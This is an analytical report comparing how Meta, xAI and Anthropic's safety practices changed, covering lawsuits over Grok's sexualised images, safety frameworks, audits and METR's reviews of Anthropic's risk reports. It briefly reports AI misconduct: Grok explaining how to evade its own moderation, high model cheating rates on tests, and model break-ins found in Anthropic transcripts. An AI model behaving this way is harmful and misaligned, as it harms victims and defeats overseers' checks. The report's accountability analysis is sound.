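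Testing accounts for less than half of Meta's gains, and possibly very little of them. The rest came from safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, where scores depend heavily on documents and survey answers.

Meta's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, now covers catastrophic risks. It only just counts as practice, because it costs Meta little until someone claims the money. Meta could show that the bounty matters by publishing how many reports it has received, how many it paid for and how long the repairs took. A researcher who finds a flaw can also submit it and time the reply.

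Zuckerberg's account of the delayed Muse model would be better evidence if outsiders could check it. Companies delay models for many reasons, including disappointing performance, and a chief executive asked about safety has an incentive to give the most flattering one. A statement that named the test the model failed, the original release date and the change Meta then made would be much harder to fake.

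Outside tests of Meta's models are moderately encouraging. Its Muse Spark models did well in prompt injection tests in July 2026 and on CheatBench in October. But both results come from one recent family of models, so they don't show how much Meta had improved by then.

### The price of criticising Meta

Meta's treatment of critics has not improved in the same way. The institute's complaint about a non-disparagement agreement almost certainly refers to Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy whom Facebook fired in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, accuses Zuckerberg and other executives of disturbing behaviour. Meta calls the book false and obtained an emergency order from a private arbitrator that stops her from promoting it or criticising the company.

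Wynn-Williams sued in June 2026 to overturn the order. According to WTOP's *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to ‘silence’ her memoir, ‘Careless People’* (2026), she claims that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each violation and sends people to photograph her at public events. She also claims that Meta objected to her sitting silently on a festival panel because the other panellists were critics of the company. Meta replied that she was using the courts to sell books and that an arbitrator had already found her in breach of an agreement for which she had accepted a large payment. Eslinger (2026), in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, puts that payment at $780,000, which is less than the penalties for sixteen violations would total.

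On 4 September the judge ruled that Wynn-Williams had waited too long to go to court (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). She had taken part in the arbitration for over a year before suing. The ruling did not settle whether the agreement is fair or the book accurate.

The Wynn-Williams dispute is relevant to Meta's AI safety record because people who now test its models may sign similar agreements when they leave, and they can see what might happen if they break one. The dispute itself isn't about AI models, and Wynn-Williams left Meta long before it built the ones that matter here. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but those reports may never become public. Outsiders have heard little public criticism from Meta's AI safety staff, but that shouldn't count for much in Meta's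 favour while it is pursuing a former executive over a book.

### What the $17 billion settlement covers

The largest entry in Meta's record is mostly about social media. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, claiming that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hidden what it knew about the risks and collected data on children under 13. The parties announced a settlement on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the trial. Meta denies the allegations.

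According to TPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. It will also limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. An average year's payment would be under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Ortutay (2026) reports as $201 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

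Two other terms are more useful for tracking the company. An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and be able to communicate directly with the attorneys general. A court order will bar Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* notes that the states could enforce this order directly, without proving that Meta had broken a consumer protection law.

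The trial had already shown why such an order might be needed. The head of Instagram had publicly promoted a feature called "Take a Break", but an internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. A safeguard can exist as a company describes it and still protect almost nobody. The same could be true of a clause in an AI safety framework, and outsiders have no trial exhibits with which to check.

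Settlements of this kind have limits. The Center for Digital Democracy objected in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta would still earn nearly all its money by selling young people's attention to advertisers. The announced changes apply to Facebook and Instagram, so the auditor would not check how Meta tests its AI models, which is what the Future of Life Institute wanted an auditor to do. A judge also still had to approve the deal when California announced it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

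A 2025 episode is closer to AI safety than the settlement and probably deserves more weight in this comparison. In April, the Wall Street Journal reported sexual conversations between Meta's chatbot and users, including children, and 28 attorneys general wrote to Meta about the problem in May. In August, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document gave "romantic or sensual" conversations with children as examples of acceptable behaviour for its chatbot. Meta said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them, according to Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids*. The document is unusually direct evidence of internal practice because it set out what Meta's staff considered acceptable. On this published timeline, Meta had months of warning about the chatbot's behaviour before the press found the document.

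### xAI's file

| Date | Entry | Layer | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Draft framework, with a final version promised within three months | Promises | Undisputed |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 released without a system card | Internal practice | Undisputed |
| August 2025 | Final framework, and a card for Grok 4 | Promises, internal practice | Undisputed |
| September 2025 | Devin Kim, an engineer, loses his job | Internal practice | He alleges retaliation |
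| December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok produces sexualised images in bulk | Model behaviour, harm | The numbers are estimates |
| January 2026 | Limits on image editing | Internal practice | Their effect is in dispute |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7, with new safeguards | Model behaviour | The company's claim |
| November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon sue | Harm | Allegations, which the company answers |

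xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft. It missed its own deadline in May 2025 for the final version and published that in August, more than three months late. Grok 4 came out in July, and its system card followed about six weeks later. A late card is better than none, but for those six weeks people used the model without knowing what xAI had tested. A card that comes out after a release also can't show that the results influenced the decision to release.

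By mid-2026 xAI had a fuller framework, though the institute's panel doubted that it bound the company to anything. The panel found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and no data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research. In the institute's list of each company's progress, xAI's entry is blank, as are those of DeepSeek and Mistral. In xAI's favour, a headline linked from Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) lists it with Microsoft and Google among companies that would give the American government early access to their models.

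### The sexualised images of winter 2025–26

Grok is available through X, Musk's social network. In December 2025 xAI let all users create and edit images with it, according to Virginia's lawsuit. People soon used it to undress women in photographs and post the results, and some of the images appeared to show children.

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It estimated that Grok generated and posted about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January. About 23,000 of them, or one every 41 seconds on average, appeared to depict children. Musk wrote in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*. His denial could be sincere without contradicting the estimate, because he referred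 only to naked images and the estimate covers sexualised ones.

xAI reacted within weeks. It first stopped non-paying users from making images. In mid-January it restricted image editing and blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". On 26 January a group of 35 attorneys general demanded more, as described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026). They acknowledged what xAI had already done but asked how it would prevent new images, remove existing ones and deal with the users responsible, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*.

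The first fixes were probably incomplete. In early February, Reuters journalists found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. The company did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Outsiders in this field rarely test a specific fix so soon after a company announces it, and this test is better evidence than either side's general statements.

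### What Virginia and Oregon allege

Baltimore sued over the images in March 2026, and more than a dozen individuals have brought cases. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. They sued under consumer protection law, so they have to show that the company misled people about Grok's safety, not only that Grok caused harm.

Virginia alleges that xAI removed industry-standard safeguards and promoted a "spicy mode" to attract users. It quotes Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. It also alleges that X's January statements about its new limits were misleading because users could still make the sexual images through Grok's separate app and website. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) notes that both states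 rely heavily on investigative journalism.

The allegation about staff is the most relevant to internal practice. The states claim that the team responsible for testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three people, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*. The Washington Post reported that xAI's safety team had only a few people while rivals had large ones, according to HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη Washington Post*, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. These three sources may not be independent, because the states and the institute's panel could both have drawn on press reports. xAI could refute the states' claim by publishing how many people tested Grok's safeguards in each month of 2025.

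American companies report suspected child exploitation to a national centre, which passes usable reports to the police. Oregon alleges that fewer than 13,500 of xAI's more than 135,000 reports, or under 10%, were usable when they arrived, because the others lacked basic information such as a location. A large number of reports is not a bad sign in itself, but sending reports that police can't use is a failure, and a fairly easy one to fix. The complaint uses the word "initially", so xAI may have supplied the missing details later.

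The states also cite a rise in reported cases of child abuse material made with Grok between December 2025 and June 2026. If that rise reflects new images, xAI's January changes did not solve the problem. The rise could also reflect better detection, or delays in reporting images from the winter.

The company denies that it has been indifferent. In a statement quoted in Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, it called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place in Grok. It said it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. X's safety team added that automatic filters now check requests and the resulting images. SpaceX, xAI's owner, is also suing at least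 two people it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse material.

xAI has taken a narrower view of its duties in Britain, where Jess Asato, a member of parliament, is suing over sexualised images of her. The company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content can't breach anyone's right to privacy. It can consistently make this argument and still forbid such images itself. But if the argument succeeds, British victims will have to rely on a company policy that xAI can change whenever it likes.

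It is also unclear how much of the problem was technical. Virginia argues that most major developers designed their products so that users could not make sexualised images. If that is right, xAI could have adopted a known safeguard but chose a different design. That would reflect worse on its priorities, but it would also mean that xAI could improve this part of its record quickly if it wanted to.

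### Who resisted safety work at xAI?

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. He sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Kim claims that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond.

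Other former employees blame Musk. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one told The Verge in early 2026 that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. The Washington Post, as relayed by HuffPost Greece, similarly reported that Musk pressed staff to increase the seconds users spent with Grok, while the company loosened its limits on sexual content and launched sexualised characters despite internal warnings. About half of xAI's founders had left by then. Musk said some departures were part of a reorganisation to improve speed.

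Kim is suing Musk's company and has no obvious reason to flatter Musk, which makes his account of Musk's wishes more credible. But the account also helps Kim's case by making Ba look insubordinate. Both versions could be partly true, since Musk may have wanted tests for weapons risks and disliked limits on sexual content. For an outsider judging xAI, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because under either version the staff who wanted safeguards lacked the power to get them. Either Musk wanted safety testing and his co-founder was able to ignore him, or he did not and nobody below him could insist on it.

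Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation, when bad publicity would have done the most damage. That may explain the timing, but it is no reason to think his claims are false. His new job is a more awkward complication, because in June he was named president of the Center for AI Safety, which runs CheatBench, a test on which Grok has had some of the worst results. There is no sign that he influenced those results, and Grok 4.7 also had a high cheating rate, 50.9%, on Gray Swan's separate test. Even so, the centre should mention the lawsuit whenever it publishes figures for Grok.

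### Grok 4.7's safeguards

xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026 and said it had set records on two benchmarks, LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks malicious requests about biology and hacking. These are the company's own figures, as reported by Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

The claim may well be true. A developer can teach a model to refuse dangerous biology questions without reducing its tendency to cheat, so the record scores and the 50.9% are compatible. Together they would suggest that the company has worked on the misuse risks its framework names and neglected the rest. Virginia's complaint also concerns images of real people, which neither benchmark covers. Virginia's investigators reportedly found cases where Grok explained how to get around its own moderation.

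Readers would conclude that xAI's models had become among the safest available if they saw only the launch announcement, and that nothing had changed if they saw only the lawsuits. An inexpensive outside test of Grok 4.7 on both harmful and harmless requests about biology and hacking would settle the narrower claim.

### Musk's warnings did not predict xAI's conduct

Meta now has a better safety record than xAI, though their leaders' public statements about AI risk would have suggested the opposite. Musk has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade. In March 2023 he signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He founded xAI the same year and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Zuckerberg had dismissed talk of AI doomsday as irresponsible in 2017.

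xAI's practice fell short even on the risks Musk took most seriously. His warnings were about human extinction, but the institute found no sign of continuing work on existential safety at xAI. The missing tests of whether xAI's models can automate AI research also concern the kind of runaway progress he has warned about. A person can fear extinction and still regard limits on sexual images or offensive answers as censorship. That view might explain why xAI had weak limits on such content, but it doesn't explain the gaps in its work on extreme risks.

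Musk's position on regulation is less clear. In 2024 he supported a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, which the governor vetoed. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, arguing that the state was trying to impose its own views on AI systems (Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, 2026). Colorado presents the law as a ban on discrimination by algorithms, so opposing it is consistent with supporting rules on catastrophic risks. Outsiders should record the lawsuit as opposition to one law, not to safety rules in general.

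Two companies are too few to establish a rule about leaders' opinions. They do show that a leader's opinions should be recorded as promises, if at all, because opinions are easy to express and don't commit the company to anything.

### Which changes are established?

We consider a direction of change established if evidence from more than one period supports it and that evidence does not come only from the company or from its opponents in court. Few of the eight cases meet this standard.

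| Layer | Company | Direction | Established? | Next event to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | Meta | More detailed but less binding | Yes | Whether the next framework has measurable thresholds and an outside audit |
| Promises | xAI | From nothing to a weak framework | Yes | Whether a revision ties thresholds to release decisions |
| Internal practice | Meta | More testing, no more tolerance of criticism | Only in part | Whether outside testers finish before the next major model is released, and can publish freely |
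| Internal practice | xAI | Apparently poor throughout | No | Company records on testing staff that emerge in court |
| Model behaviour | Meta | Fairly good, trend unknown | No | The next Muse model's results on the same version of the same tests |
| Model behaviour | xAI | Poor on cheating, with claimed gains in refusals | No | An outside test of Grok's refusals, and the next Grok's cheating rate |
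| Harm | Meta | Serious, mostly from social media | No | The auditor's findings, if the court approves the settlement |
| Harm | xAI | Much worse in winter 2025–26, disputed since | The first part only | A new count of sexualised images by the same method |

The companies' promises are the easiest to judge because anyone can compare the texts. xAI's promises improved over the whole period, even though its rank fell in 2026. Someone tracking the companies without the internal practice row might conclude that xAI was improving.

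xAI's internal practice gets a "no" for a slightly odd reason. The accounts of it are almost uniformly bad, but most come from unhappy former staff and from states that are suing, and they describe a company that was careless from early on, not one that grew worse. Its fall in the ranking may therefore show outsiders learning more about an old weakness. If court records show that the testing team really did shrink, that would be evidence of decline. If they show a stable or growing team, the states will have lost one of their most damaging claims.

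The report that comes with Meta's next major model should be more informative than any new policy. If it names outside testers, gives the dates of their work and describes something Meta changed as a result, the evidence that Meta's practices have improved will be much stronger. Another long framework followed by a thin report on the model would suggest that Meta has mainly improved its documents. Given how Meta has treated Wynn-Williams, it would also help to know what the testers are allowed to say if Meta dislikes their findings.

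The institute's next survey is the quickest way to check on both companies. Meta has answered once and xAI has stopped answering, but neither is a pattern yet. If Meta answers again and xAI does not, outsiders can at least be more confident about which company is willing to answer questions.

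## Which evidence makes an improvement credible

A developer that hasn't changed can answer a survey as easily as one that has, because answering takes so little effort. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained when an action does distinguish two such groups. His example was education. Employers can't see how productive applicants are, so they may pay more to those with more schooling, even if it taught them nothing useful.

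Suppose, as Spence did, that some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones, who find studying easier, 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. If *y* is between 1 and 2, qualifying costs the less productive workers more than 1 and the more productive ones less than 1, so only the more productive workers qualify.

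The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Let *B* be what a developer gains when outsiders believe that it takes safety seriously. An action separates sincere developers from insincere ones when:

*c*_s < *B* < *c*_i

Here *c*_s is the action's cost to a sincere developer, one that would keep to safer practices even if nobody outside noticed, and *c*_i is its cost to an insincere one.

An expensive action is credible evidence of sincerity only if it would be more expensive for an insincere developer. Suppose that delaying a model loses any developer $100 million in sales. A sincere developer also cares about the harm the delay prevents, and values preventing it at $60 million, so its net cost is $40 million. If being believed is worth $70 million, only the sincere developer will delay. If it's worth $150 million, both will, and outsiders learn nothing from the delay.

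These figures are invented, but the benefit of being believed does change over time, and it is probably unusually large just before a company sells shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was preparing what could be the biggest initial public offering ever, so a sacrifice Anthropic made that month was weaker evidence of improvement than the same sacrifice two years earlier.

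### Five actions compared

The table lists five ways a developer can try to convince outsiders that it has changed, starting with the one that would usually hurt an insincere developer most.

| Action | Cost to an insincere developer | Difficulty of reversal | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a profitable model | High and certain | The lost sales are gone, but the next model may not wait | The delay, but rarely the reason |
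| Giving a body power to stop a release | Potentially very high, but nothing until the body acts | High if a law or charter grants the power, low if executives do | That the power exists, but seldom whether it works |
| Giving outsiders power to publish | High if the developer has something to hide | Moderate, because the outsiders can announce that they have lost it | The terms and the reports |
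| Hiring a safety team | Moderate | Low | Roughly how many people, but little about their influence |
| Publishing a framework | Very low | Very low | The text |

How the five rank depends on the standard used. A legal power to stop releases is the hardest to reverse, while a power to publish is the easiest to verify. For an outsider who could ask for only one, the power to publish is probably the best choice. A developer with more to hide loses more by granting it, so it comes closest to Spence's condition.

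Of these kinds of evidence, a published safety framework demands the least from a developer and is the easiest to reverse, but it can quickly improve the developer's standing. In SaferAI's ratings of published frameworks, Meta scored half as much as Google DeepMind in October 2024 but was ahead of it in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Companies can also disown what they wrote. When a reporter asked about Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its ASL-4 tests in advance, a spokesperson called that version of the policy "outdated", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

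Hiring safety staff is a somewhat better sign, because the company has to pay them every month. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has set up a team to investigate the risks of increasingly capable models, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But work that makes models more reliable also makes them easier to sell, so a company with no particular interest in safety might hire some of the same people. A company can also dissolve such a team faster than it built it, and xAI has allegedly made cuts to its testing team.

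The value of a power to stop releases depends on who holds it. In Zvi's reading, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy lets the company's chief executive, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, among others, veto big advances. The chief executive could always stop a release, so his veto adds nothing, but the trust's could add a good deal. However, thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust, which can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, had not done so for the August 2026 report. When a body never uses its powers, outsiders can't tell whether it is unwilling to use them or hasn't needed to.

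An evaluator's right to publish can also be limited. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publish two reports on whether its models could work against their developers. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

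The clause on employees could matter a great deal, because OpenAI's own staff were the first to notice the trouble that led to the Hugging Face attack. Under these terms, OpenAI could keep an account like theirs out of a report unless Apollo found other proof. But Apollo has the right to disclose a refusal, which makes refusing less attractive. Such disclosures would hurt an insincere developer more than a sincere one, because the insincere developer would have more to refuse.

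### A worked example with invented numbers

Outsiders can start with a rough probability that a laggard has truly changed, then adjust it for each sign of improvement. They might start at 20%. That number is invented, but it seems reasonable given how rarely companies in older industries appear to have gone from laggard to leader.

It's easiest to work in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. For each sign, the outsider estimates how common it is among developers that have changed and among those that haven't, divides the first figure by the second, and multiplies the odds by the result.

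| Sign | Developers that have changed and show it | Developers that have not changed and show it | Multiply the odds by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New framework | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Access for outside testers | 60% | 30% | 2 | 38% |
| Costly delay | 30% | 10% | 3 | 64% |

The three signs together multiply the odds by 7.2, from 0.25 to 1.8, and 1.8 ÷ 2.8 is about 64%.

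Suppose the outsider then learns that the developer held the model back because it lacked the computing power to serve customers. A developer that hadn't changed would have waited too, so the delay's factor is perhaps only 1.2. It is slightly more than 1 because a developer that had changed would be more likely to use the time for testing. The odds are now 0.25 × 1.2 × 2 × 1.2, or 0.72, so the probability falls from above 50% to about 42%.

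The reason often stays unknown. An outsider who still finds the two explanations equally likely after weighing all the evidence should average the two results, which gives 53%.

Bad news should count too, with factors below 1, because someone who multiplies only for good news will eventually conclude that any developer that issues enough announcements has changed. Suppose the developer in the 64% case refused to say what it had done about a serious adverse finding. If unchanged developers refuse twice as often as changed ones, the odds would halve to 0.9 and the probability would fall to 47%.

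The percentages are much less exact than they look. An outsider who started at 10% would reach only 44% on the same three signs. The method can still help two people who disagree about a developer find out whether they differ on the starting point, the value of a delay or the reason for it.

### When several signs have one cause

Multiplying the factors is valid only if, once the outsider knows whether the developer has changed, one sign doesn't make another more likely. This assumption fails when the signs have the same cause. Suppose a developer with a poor record publishes a framework, appoints a safety director and lets in an auditor, and an outsider gives each sign a factor of 2. Together they raise the chance that the developer has changed from 20% to 67%. But if it did all three because one large customer demanded them before signing a contract, they amount to one sign, and a single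 factor of 2 raises the chance to only 33%.

Estimating each new factor among developers that already show the earlier signs avoids this. If every company that wants the contract appoints a safety director, whether or not it has changed, the appointment has a factor of 1 for anyone who already knows the company wants the contract.

Several signs of improvement can have a single cause. Meta rose in the AI Safety Index, but its answer to one survey may have helped its grades in two domains. New laws can also lead several developers to publish frameworks, reports and reporting channels before the same deadline.

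News coverage can also make one piece of evidence look like several. METR's two documents of 5 November 2026 on the pace of Anthropic's research led to many articles, including KSL's report and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which share much of their text. All of the articles rest on the same investigation, so an outsider should count it only once.

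### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow the improvement of its models. Then a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. In October Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, responded by asking, in effect, what kind of company Anthropic was. He listed nine points, which thezvi reproduced with Amodei's reply.

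Four of Calvin's points were about speed. Anthropic had a team designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on computing to speed up its research, and had said that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two were about the company's promises. It had dropped its general pause commitment and had written a separate compliance framework that, according to Calvin, puts no binding limits on the internal use of models.

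The other three were about how Anthropic deals with government. It had written to Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked that letter back. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". And its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

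Amodei called the first four points ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He defended the two changes to Anthropic's promises as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the last three matters better. He then argued that Anthropic's costly actions for safety over the past year "far outweigh" Calvin's list. Among his examples were these five:

| Action, as Amodei described it | What it cost Anthropic | A possible commercial motive |
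|---|---|---|
| Strict filters on biology questions | Frustrated biologists, whom competitors court with looser filters | Fear of blame for a disaster |
| Keeping Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 | Much of a lead of several months | A shortage of computing power |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Short-term sales | Keeping its technology from competitors |
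| Supporting controls on chip exports to China | Friction with partners on whom it depends | Slowing Chinese competitors |
| Supporting California's Senate Bill 53 and a government power to block releases | Political attacks | Rules that burden smaller rivals more |

The third column contains conjectures, and Amodei noted that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Thezvi accepted that the actions had been expensive and didn't think any of them was a scheme, but suspected that other considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

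A company can sincerely care about safety and also have a commercial motive. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the industry's views on safety were "very genuinely held", although the companies were vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thought the leading American developers were calling for a slower pace partly out of concern for safety and partly out of "commercial anxiety" about Chinese models. Outsiders need to estimate whether a company that cared only about profit would have done the same thing, but they don't need to settle which motive is stronger.

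Comparing Anthropic with its rivals is a rough way to check whether fear of blame explains its stricter biology filters. Other developers would also get the blame if their models helped someone make a biological weapon, but Amodei says some of them advertise looser filters. If he is right, fear of blame doesn't fully explain Anthropic's choice. The filters are also the easiest item for outsiders to confirm, because anyone can send the same harmless biology questions to several models and count the refusals. The delay of the Mythos models was probably more expensive, but outsiders can verify only its dates.

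The same check helps with an episode outside those five. In July 2026 the head of Nvidia led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap open ones threaten its business, but the same is true of Google and OpenAI, which both signed. Commercial interest therefore doesn't fully explain Anthropic's refusal, though Google and OpenAI may have had their own reasons to please Nvidia.

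Amodei's defence on speed is weaker. He argues that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". He may be right, but a company sincerely following this strategy could buy computing power and accelerate research, or it could hold a model back. Outsiders can therefore learn little about Anthropic's sincerity from either kind of conduct.

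In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its investigation ran from mid-August to late October, covering the weeks before and after Amodei called for a slower pace. He had asked the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic broke no promise by continuing while other developers did too. But Anthropic hadn't visibly given up anything by making the call, so the call does not yet count as a costly signal.

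Amodei and Calvin were partly arguing about different things. When a developer makes a sacrifice for safety, that is evidence mainly about how it treats the risk being addressed. Anthropic's filters are good evidence that it takes biological weapons seriously, but very little evidence of whether it would slow its research. Both men invite readers to compare the lengths of two lists, which hides the differences between the risks that the items address.

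### Graded audits

Unlike either man, outside auditors could offer an informed view without having a stake in the answer. An "audit" can now mean anything from a few days with a finished model to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make these differences explicit. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

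Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Level 4 would provide "treaty-grade" assurance, presumably strong enough for governments that distrust each other. Under the proposal, an auditor would examine not only released models but also how a developer uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions, and would check the developer's claims against non-public evidence.

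*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a general baseline for frontier AI. If The Decoder is right that this is close to current practice, a laggard that reaches level 1 has only caught up with the norm.

The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the developer is. A company could receive a terrible report from a level 3 audit, and a press release that announced only the level would be accurate but misleading, so outsiders should ask for the findings as well. They should also remember that mandatory certification under Responsible Care had no detectable effect on accidents.

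AVERI's funding gives it interests to declare. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and its donors included the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability. He may be right, but an institute that proposes standards for developers should still disclose how much of its money comes from their employees.

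### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025 Anthropic has published reports arguing that the catastrophic risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed several of the reports. In the most instructive review, from May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and badly framed, and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before automating it completely.

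METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

For someone judging a developer, METR's criticism of the method matters more than its agreement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low. Anthropic would have to assess more capable models too, and a weak method that gave the right answer about Opus 4.6 could give the wrong answer about one of them.

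By November the margin had narrowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL reported that METR also said Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much the company's research was accelerating. METR had said in May that Anthropic's argument left out this danger.

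Readers can't check the most important evidence behind these reviews, which limits how far they can trust them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up.

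That reason is plausible, but it would also suit a company with something to hide. METR's terms reduce the problem because they let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Still, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment for its work, though developers give it free access to their models.

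The absence of redactions can be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. However, they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they had seen less that the company might want to remove. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has since given up its veto over the risk analysis of six METR staff who have nearly the same access as its own risk team. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, warned that six people will have time to examine only part of a leading developer's work.

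Outside review can improve a developer's conduct before the reviewers reach any conclusion. In August 2026, while Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, they came across a set that their July search for break-ins had missed, and found a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The first search was inadequate, but the company documented how it fixed the problem and gave numbers that a later investigator could check.

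### A test for calling a former laggard a leader

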